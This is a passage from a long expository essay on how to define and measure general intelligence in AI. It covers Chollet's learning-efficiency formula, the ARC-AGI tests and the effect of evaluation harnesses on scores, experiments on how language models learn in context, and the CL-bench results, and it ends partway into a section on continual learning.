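Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that nothing is truly general, including people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but good chess programs beat him easily. People evolved to learn what mattered for survival, and they rarely notice how much lies outside that range. Machines are limited too, because a machine that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want separate AIs for different tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

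Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk say that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For an AGI score, these limits matter more than the ideal case, because evaluators test systems with limited time and memory.

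Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. But Pfister and Jud (2025) observe in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that there is nothing to learn in a completely random world, so nobody needs a method that works there. One method can still be better than another across all the worlds that have some regularity.

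Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all of these tasks at once. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

They present this as a practical advantage, arguing that a definition based on doing gives evaluators an endless list of tasks to test, while one based on learning gives them a clear metric. But evaluators can't measure how fast a system learns without first choosing what it should learn. Suppose two systems take the following times to reach a professional standard.

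| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Translating Korean into English | 40 hours | 15 hours |
| Average | 25 hours | 22.5 hours |

System B learns faster on average if bookkeeping and translation count equally. If bookkeeping counts twice as much as translation, System A is faster, with an average of 20 hours compared with 25 for System B.

An evaluator also has to choose when to start counting learning time. If System B's developers had already trained it on thousands of Korean novels, its 15 hours would leave out most of its training. The ranking also depends on how much time the evaluator allows for learning. One system might get 60% of translations right after an hour and never do better than 80%, while another gets 40% right after an hour and 95% after ten. The first system would lead after one hour but trail after ten. Evaluators could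 also count examples or money instead of hours, which might change the ranking again.

Testing a sample of tasks would solve much of this if a fast learner in one field were usually a fast learner in others. But Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to specialize, and a specialist in proteins might learn about a new protein quickly and about laundry slowly. The more systems specialize, the less an evaluator can conclude from a sample. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful because they think the answer hardly affects their argument, but it could easily affect a system's score.

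Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, but the two definitions treat existing knowledge very differently. Goldfeder's group expects fast learners to have already picked up a lot of generic knowledge from unlabelled data. That knowledge is an advantage if one measures only speed, but Chollet counts it against the learner.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weaker evidence of a general ability to learn in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program's skill may come from rules its programmers wrote or from millions of practice games. Chollet says that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding knowledge or training data, without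 making it any better at handling what is new.

He therefore separates the learner from what it produces. The learner, which he calls the intelligent system, practises a task with feedback and then produces a skill program, a frozen version of its ability at that task. An evaluator tests the program in new situations. For example, a procedure for training neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game would be a skill program.

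Skill is the program's average score over all possible test situations. The program has solved the task if its skill is above a threshold, θ, that the evaluator chooses. The system's scope is the set of tasks it can learn to solve that have some value to the evaluator.

The other three terms are priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Chollet measures all of them using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. S is the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S) is its length. H(S | L) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use L, the learner as it was before training, without counting L's length.

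Priors are the share of the solution that the learner starts with:

P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S)

If the solution takes 100 bits to write from scratch and 80 bits using what the learner already knows, P is 0.2. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so knowing the kings of France barely lowers the score of a system that learns to play bridge.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information the learner receives, summed over all training steps and divided by H(S). Repetition counts only for a learner that still needs it. If a fast learner understands everything after 10 lessons and a slow one needs 100, Chollet counts 10 lessons for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one, even if both take the whole course.

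Generalization difficulty, G, is the share of the solution that would still be missing even for someone who had the learner and the shortest program that gets everything right in training. With T standing for that program, the formula is

G = H(S | T, L) / H(S)

Chollet uses points on a line to show that the shortest summary of past data can leave out something a system will need later. Suppose a system has seen the point −0.75, labeled "false", and the point 0.15, labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

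The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value of solving the task. The sum runs over every curriculum C, or course of training, that brings the system to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets about half the credit. In another version, Chollet replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

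### Equal skill from unequal experience

Suppose three systems learn to shelve books under an unfamiliar classification scheme, and all reach the threshold of 0.8 every time. The value of the task is 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Former librarian | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

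The quick learner's score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The slow learner starts with the same knowledge and ends up shelving books just as well, but needs three times as much experience and so scores half as much.

The former librarian scores lowest, although it needed no more training than the quick learner. Its prior knowledge lowers the score by adding to the total that Chollet divides by and by reducing generalization difficulty, because less of the solution is new to the system. Without the reduction in generalization difficulty, the librarian would score 0.5, the same as the slow learner. A library that needed someone to start immediately would probably hire the librarian.

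The formula also raises the dispute over weights that affects the ten-ability score, because each task's value, ω, works as its weight. Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks that don't. Evaluators who use the ten-ability score must choose ten weights, but those who use Chollet's formula must choose a value for every task in a set that may be infinite.

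The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but not its mathematics. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that generalization difficulty, a ratio of two program lengths, can depend almost entirely on the programming language used to write the solutions. If the lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million units longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1.

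Gurevich accepts in principle that people could agree on a single language with as little built-in information as possible. That would not solve his other problem, that no computer program can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. He thinks Chollet's approach can do without the formula and use the mathematics only as inspiration. This seems right, because Chollet wants to guide the design of tests and says he does not offer the one true definition. His own test does not require anyone to calculate the formula.

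### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published that test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), together with his definition. Each puzzle has about three example pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to pick out the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct.

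The puzzles are meant to require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as simple geometry, counting to about ten and the idea that objects persist. He wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private so that neither systems nor their developers could prepare for them.

An ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It measures skill at unfamiliar puzzles, and Chollet tries to make it reflect learning efficiency by controlling the other factors. He limits priors by relying on core knowledge, limits experience by giving few examples, and requires generalization by using a new rule in every puzzle. If any of these controls fails, a system can score highly without learning efficiently.

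Pfister and Jud report that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved 21% of the private puzzles, and that the record rose to 30% by 2023 and 53.5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of a similar set of 100 puzzles without the competition's limits on computing, at an estimated cost of $346,000. A cheaper run solved 75.7% for about $20 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured grids but used harder rules. A puzzle may require several rules at once, or a rule that changes with the context. Its designers wanted to make it harder to succeed by trying huge numbers of simple rules. Aguilera Briones reports that the best result in the 2025 competition was 24%. Competition entries run on limited hardware, so this score does not measure what the largest models could do.

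ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model loses marks if it needs more actions than that. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

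People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but a typical person scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Models improved quickly in 2026. OpenAI reports scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

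GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model must select which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

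| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol's result came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

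### What explains the high scores

Better fluid reasoning is part of the explanation. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they won. ARC Prize also found that Astra used its own compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. A system that was only recalling answers would not need these notes, and the games behind the headline scores are not public.

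Scores also depend on how the harness manages context. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than it looked, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect too. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

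The two harnesses affected how much of its own work a model could keep, but neither gave it the rules of a game. Reasoning and retention therefore depend on each other even within a single game. A player who works out on the third move that red doors need a key, but forgets it by the fifth, will have to keep rediscovering it.

There is a case for either score as the fairer measure of Astra's ability to learn. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the human standard could remember their own thoughts. Chollet's definition gives some support to the higher score, because he wants evaluators to control for knowledge about the world but counts built-in methods of learning as part of intelligence. Keeping one's earlier reasoning looks like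 a method of learning, whereas a harness full of tips about grid games would be supplying knowledge.

Retention can't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol with the Standard harness. Better reasoning could, but so could more practice on similar games during training, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much practice Astra had. According to Pfister and Jud, some systems in the 2024 competition had a similar kind of practice, because entrants trained them on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Entrants could also run their programs on the private puzzles hundreds of times and adjust the programs based on the results.

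In *Defining intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence, in people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. They argue that the usual ways of training and testing AI systems lead to artificial achievement or expertise instead. Similarly, a pupil who has practised 50 past papers may get the same mark as one who has never seen the exam before, but the second pupil's mark is better evidence of intelligence, as opposed to achievement.

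Gignac and Szodorai's distinction depends on a system's history, so an evaluator can't draw it from a score alone. Achievement is still just as useful, since someone who needs a bridge inspected wants an engineer who has practised. But the distinction helps explain why two people can accept every number in Astra's results and still disagree about whether they show intelligence.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, praised how efficiently Astra learns to deal with new environments in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it does not claim that Astra has reached this. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks. TNW quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

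Astra was also efficient in only one sense. Its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula counts information, but he notes that evaluators could also consider computing, time, energy or the risk of learning by trial and error. For example, a system that learns to drive after only two crashes needs little experience, but its way of learning is still dangerous.

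### Treating knowledge as a cost

The former librarian scored badly in the shelving example because it already knew a lot. This seems perverse if the goal is to measure how capable a system is. It also fits poorly with evidence that people understand and remember more about subjects they already know.

Chollet accepts part of this objection. He says skill is a perfectly good measure for a system needed for only one particular task, but his definition is for systems that must handle situations their developers did not foresee. Prior knowledge can also raise a system's score in his formula if it reduces the experience needed by more than it adds to priors. If the quick learner had begun with priors of 0.25 and needed experience of only 0.05, the sum of the two would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Its score would rise from 1.0 to 1.33, as long as generalization difficulty stayed at 0.5.

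Chollet also thinks that people generalize well because of what they are born with, since any learner needs some assumptions about the world. But his distinction between methods of learning and knowledge is hard to apply to anything acquired after birth. Algebra, for example, is knowledge that students learn at school, but it is also a method for learning physics. Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective. An evaluator would count algebra against a system if they treated it as knowledge, but not if they treated it as a method of learning.

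The problem is worse for language models, because nobody can say how much of the solution to a new task was already in their training data. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which a person and a model trained on much of the internet do not have. ARC Prize tries to avoid this problem by using games that require only core knowledge, so that knowing more should not help. This removes the advantage of knowing history or law, but not the advantage of having practiced on other grid games.

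Chollet suggests another approach that would solve part of this problem. Developers would train a system on one game, and independent evaluators would then test it on games of the same kind that the developers had never seen. A system trained on *Dota 2*, for example, might have to learn *League of Legends*. Its score would depend on how much practice it needed to reach a set standard. Evaluators would not need to measure everything the system knew, but they would still have to make sure nobody had trained it on the second game.

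### Whether grid puzzles represent learning

Pfister and Jud have a different objection, that ARC-AGI-1 contains only one type of problem. Every rule combines a small number of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour. A system can also test each possible rule on the examples before it answers, so it can try enormous numbers of rules until one fits. Pfister and Jud argue that this is how o3 got its score. Most problems do not allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't test many ways of taking a corner before choosing one.

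ARC-AGI-3 only partly answers this objection. A player must find out what the problem is before solving it, and loses marks for unnecessary actions, so trying everything no longer works well. But the games are still small grids that behave the same way every time. Pfister and Jud would prefer to test systems in about ten very different simulated worlds, such as a Mars base the system must build or a market it must predict. That would cover more kinds of learning, but evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give each world, and success on a simulated planet with four dimensions might not predict much about how well a system does office work.

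Researchers could settle some of this by checking whether systems with higher ARC-AGI scores also learn other things faster. Chollet said in 2019 that nobody had shown that scores on his test predict performance on other tasks, and that his hopes for it were highly speculative. Astra's results make such a study possible. If systems that learn these games quickly are also quick to learn to handle insurance claims or run laboratory equipment, the games measure something general. Otherwise, a near-perfect score mainly shows that a system can learn this kind of game.

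Even if the scores did predict how quickly systems learn elsewhere, they would not measure whether systems remember what they learn. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task in its original state, without anything it learned from the last one. He says that the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime. As it stands, a system that learned every task very well and forgot it overnight could get a very high score. Evaluators would need a separate test of learning across sessions to detect the forgetting.

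## How training gives language models the ability to learn within a context

A language model in ordinary use is much like the learner in Chollet's formula, which starts every task in its original state. The model's parameters are frozen, but it can still learn an unfamiliar task from its prompt, the material a user gives it. Developers originally trained models to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and found that the models could also learn from examples, which they had not been designed to do.

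Cattell's investment theory holds that people use fluid reasoning to build up knowledge. In language models the order is reversed, and the ability to learn develops from exposure to knowledge. If stored knowledge produces that ability, anyone who gives extra weight to abilities that generate others should also give some extra weight to knowledge. But training text contains much besides facts, and researchers have tried to find out which parts of it produce the ability to learn.

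### Learning two characters from eight examples

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets, each labelled with a number. They then tested it on two characters that had not appeared in training. The prompt contained four images of each, in random order, with the label 0 after every image of the first character and 1 after every image of the second. An unlabelled ninth image showed one of the two characters, and the model had to supply its label.

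A transformer can do this in four steps:

1. It turns each image and each label into a list of numbers.
2. It combines each label with the image just before it, so that the label carries information about what the character looks like.
3. It compares the ninth image with the earlier ones and pays most attention to the labels of those that resemble it.
4. It gives the label that received the most attention.

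Suppose the ninth image has a similarity score of 2 with each image of the first character and 0 with each image of the second. The transformer calculates e^score for every image and divides each result by the total. Each image of the first character gets 22% of the attention and each image of the second gets 3%. The label 0 therefore gets 88% altogether, and the model answers 0.

If the next prompt swaps the labels, the same calculation gives the answer 1, even though no parameter has changed. The parameters contain a general method for matching a new item with earlier ones, which the model applies to the facts in the prompt.

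### What the training data must contain

Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could have memorized all the labels and ignored the prompt. To find out what would make it use the prompt instead, Chan and colleagues varied how often the character to be labeled had already appeared there. In "bursty" prompts, that character and one other had each appeared three times, so the model could not simply choose the most common label. The remaining prompts used characters picked at random.

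Ordinary text is bursty too. An unusual surname may occur ten times in one news article and then not again for thousands of pages. The model got better at learning new characters from examples as the number of bursty prompts in its training data increased. It also learned better when the researchers raised the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600, so that each one appeared less often.

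The researchers also tested what the model had memorized by asking for the labels of familiar characters without any examples in the prompt. Changes that improved learning from the prompt made the model worse at remembering these labels. Some models also gradually lost their ability to learn from the prompt as training continued and they memorized more.

A model could both memorize characters and learn new ones from the prompt if some characters were much more common than others in its training data. In the best case, the second most common character appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in many languages follow roughly this pattern. The model memorized the common characters but never the rare ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from the prompt even with the same data and a similar number of parameters.

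In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a model has to practise before it can learn one it has never seen. In every task, the prompt contained up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs related by a hidden rule, y = w·x plus random noise, and the model had to predict the next output. Each value of w defined a separate task.

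In the experiment, x and w were lists of eight numbers, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Suppose a model was trained only on y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt gives it the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10). A model that has memorized its training tasks will use the nearer rule, y = 3x, and predict 9 when x is 3. A model that has learned ridge regression, a general method for fitting lines, will predict about 14.3. This is slightly below the 15 given by the true rule, y = 5x, because ridge regression allows for noise and assumes that w is fairly small.

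Raventós and colleagues trained each model on about 128 million prompts and varied how many tasks those prompts covered. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions came closer to those of ridge regression. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made the model more like the memorizer below this threshold and better at new tasks above it. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks.

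The models became good at new tasks only by doing worse on the training tasks than a perfect memorizer would have. Adding layers raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorize more tasks before a general method works better. The specific thresholds don't apply to commercial models, because nobody can count the tasks in the large part of the internet they train on.

In both experiments, the ability to learn came from training on varied material that was hard to memorize. Neither experiment showed that remembering more made a model learn better. However, these were small networks trained on characters and equations, and a model needs to know the language before it can read a tax manual.

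*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) separates the method from the facts more directly. It describes language models that trained first on abstract, structured data with no information about the world, which might be strings of arbitrary symbols to sort or reverse. The models then trained on ordinary language, computer code or mathematics, and the early exercises improved the results of that later training. This is closer to Cattell's order, because practice at handling information came first and helped the models acquire knowledge afterwards. With the usual training methods, a model has to train on text before it can learn in context, but some of what makes a model a good learner can come from data that contains no facts.

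### Whether models reason from procedures or stored answers

A model that solves a maths problem may have learned how to solve it or seen the answer in training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to tell which by tracing answers back to training documents. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

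The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its error in predicting document x, and f measures how well it predicts the answer. The gradient ∇ describes how L and f respond to small changes in the parameters, and H describes how the training error curves around the parameters' final values. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that help the model predict the document also make the answer more likely.

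Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the top 500 for the answer itself. The table shows how often they found it.

| Type of question | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The answers to many steps of the reasoning problems appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence. Documents that helped with one slope problem usually helped with other slope problems with different numbers. For each of the 20 slope questions in the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or computer code. Factual answers mostly depended on a different set of documents for each question.

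This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures, at least for simple mathematics. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the models could have relied on rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for basic arithmetic, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. Their analysis also left out the later stages of training, and some of the similarity between slope problems came from the way the documents set out their steps.

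Documents that helped with one type of problem generally did not help with the others. The models seem to have learned separate methods for slopes and arithmetic, with no sign of a single ability behind both. In a person, applying a known formula to new numbers would count as crystallized ability, so these problems did not test fluid reasoning.

The findings partly support the case for accumulated competence, because stored procedures clearly help a model reason. They give much less support for giving extra weight to general knowledge. Knowing the height of every mountain in Europe may not make a model any better at calculating the slope of a line, but it would still raise the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

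### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train recent models on text and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new reasoning ability or brings out ability that the model had already gained from text.

Some argue that reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, because if a model never solves a problem, training has no success to reinforce. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and 80% afterwards. Given 200 attempts, the earlier model would have a 98% chance of solving it at least once. On this view, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at finding a solution it could already reach.

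But reliability can determine whether a model can do a long task at all. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, and would probably not succeed even once in 200. If reinforcement learning raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. The model could already do each step before this training, but for practical purposes it could not do the whole task. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a new ability. This example doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model a step it never took before.

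Many AI companies are betting that the effect goes well beyond reliability. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, they expect a model that practises millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of settings, to become a general problem solver that can pick up new skills within a session. As evidence, the essay cites the fact that models keep solving more ambitious problems over longer periods as companies do more of this training.

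The essay also gives reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning produces a general ability to learn. Models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop. According to the essay, this is because a company can run a thousand identical copies of a coding problem, but no shop will let a thousand bots practise on its checkout page. If models had gained a general ability to learn, practice at coding should have made up for more of the missing practice at shopping. This is weak evidence, though, because the essay also mentions that models see less visual material of good quality in training and that video fills up the prompt faster.

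Its other example is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may do worse on long prompts if it was trained only on short ones. The essay takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not carry over fully to long ones, but admits that this may read too much into the remark. It calls the wider question open. Companies change the training text, model size and reinforcement learning at the same time, so neither the general progress of models nor their trouble with websites can settle the question.

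The answer would affect the argument about weights. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model gained from text, then the model's reasoning ability comes mainly from that text. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, a model can become a better learner through practice without acquiring many more facts.

### Tests with invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests learning within a context on tasks meant to be closer to real work than labelling two characters. The team, from Tencent and Fudan University, had specialists write 500 contexts, each with the information needed for several tasks. One contains the legal system of a fictional country, and another is a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The specialists invented some of the material, altered some real material and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources.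 Without the contexts, the model the team tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so its existing knowledge was rarely enough to solve them.

The tasks fall into four categories. The table shows results for the best and worst of the ten models in the original study.

| What the model has to do | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply specialized knowledge, such as invented case law | 25.3% | 13.6% |
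| Follow a new system of rules, such as a game or programming language | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Carry out a procedure from a manual | 23.8% | 14.2% |
| Find patterns in data or work within a simulation | 18.1% | 8.0% |
| All tasks | 23.7% | 13.2% |

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. They did worst at finding patterns, where the model has to work out a rule from evidence in the context. This category most resembles fluid reasoning. When the context contains the rules, the model mainly has to find the right ones and apply them. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, which read like a reference manual.

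Scores have risen since then. In May, GPT-5.4 led with 27.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%, according to the Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter about AI tests. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which learned the rules of unfamiliar games very well in ARC-AGI-3, so the May scores may understate what the best models can now do. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a related test, uses everyday material such as long group chats and scattered personal records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks in April.

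These percentages make the models look worse at learning than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response meets every requirement on its checklist. The average checklist has 16.6 items. If the items were independent and equally hard, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about 25% of the tasks. Real checklists don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a score of 25% does not mean that a model failed to learn three-quarters of the material.

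In one failed drone task, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and told it to skip the safety checks with a command that does not exist. The model detected that the command was not in the manual and refused to use it. But the plan it offered instead left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

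Scores also depend heavily on how responses are marked. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the marker and found that two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the marker, reported scores of only 3.73% for GPT-5.4 and 6.56% for a Gemini Pro model. The paper attributes the low scores to formatting errors and perhaps overly strict marking. Scores from different groups are therefore hard to compare, and even the ranking of models may change.

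### Why models fail to use what they read

Models rarely fail CL-bench tasks for lack of information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked thousands of the benchmark's requirements and traced 95.5% to the task or its context. Only 0.4% had no basis in either, and the rest were snippets too short to judge.

According to Dou and colleagues, 55% of GPT-5.1's failed responses ignored something in the context, 62% misused something and 35% broke the formatting instructions, with many responses doing more than one of these. The better models ignored less of the context but misused it about as often as the weaker ones. Noticing a rule and applying it correctly therefore seem to be partly separate skills. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version of the test that includes images, is designed to separate them further, with different levels for finding information, using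 a new piece of information and learning new knowledge well enough to apply it elsewhere.

All the models got worse as the material grew longer. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% with low reasoning effort to 23.7% with high effort, but GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and did worse on some. GPT-5.2 also scored lower than GPT-5.1 overall, although it is newer.

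A model can do better if it studies the material first. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), models turned each context into a set of written skills and consulted them during the tasks. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. GPT-4.1 with these skills narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro without them (15.8%). But *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* compared twelve methods and found that they did little better than giving the model the whole context.

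GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to account for in an AGI score. Its parameters and the facts it was given did not change, but it learned about one and a half times as much from those facts, judging by the share of tasks it solved. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's ability to learn has to decide whether to allow such notes, much as ARC Prize had to decide what a player could keep between moves.

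### Whether knowledge deserves the credit

The way developers build language models gives supporters of accumulated competence a strong argument. A transformer with random parameters can learn nothing from a drone manual, but after training on a vast amount of text, it can learn at least some of what the manual teaches. If an AGI score should reward whatever produces other abilities, it seems that it should reward the knowledge a model gained from text, since training on text produced the ability to learn from the manual.

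The argument equates the training text with the knowledge a model gains from it. Chan and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on text gives a model both remembered facts and a method for learning from the prompt. There can be a trade-off between the two, since the changes that made their models better at learning from the prompt also made them remember less. Commercial models have improved in both knowledge and in-context learning, but larger training runs could explain both gains.

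Another reply is that the training algorithm turned text into an ability to learn, and that algorithm is not part of the model people use. This training was finished when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and the facts in the model's parameters would not further improve its ability to learn, however many conversations it had. Extra weight for generating that ability would reward OpenAI's training methods in a score that is supposed to describe GPT-5.1.

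This reply is a stronger argument against giving extra weight to facts than against giving extra weight to procedures. Some of what a model already knows still helps it learn after training. A model that has learned how to calculate a slope uses that procedure on each new slope problem. It also needs its knowledge of English, and often of law or programming, to understand the material in a prompt. Dou and colleagues similarly describe context learning as a combination of new knowledge and reasoning the model already has.

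A stored method for learning from examples is both existing knowledge and an ability to learn, so the two sides are partly arguing over the same thing. An evaluator can avoid classifying it by directly testing how well the model uses unfamiliar material. The ten-ability framework barely does this, since its closest task, the sorting-rule test, counts for only one point.

In-context learning is a questionable reason to give the ability to learn more weight than existing knowledge, because what a model learns this way lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. A model with frozen parameters can pick up the same skill in a thousand separate prompts and be no better at it than after the first.

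## Keeping what is learned: continual learning and its measurement

A model that learns a skill from its prompt has to learn it again once the prompt is gone. To make the learning last, developers can change the model's parameters, build a memory into the network, or let the model keep records outside the network. With each method, the model can still lose or misuse what it learned earlier. Measuring this learning is also difficult, because a system that does well after a month of work may have done just as well on the first day.

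### Why new learning overwrites old

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on the current examples. Errors on older examples don't count unless developers include those examples again. Take a tiny network that estimates delivery times with only two parameters, *a* and *b*:

days = a × (1 if the parcel goes abroad, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if it is heavy, otherwise 0)

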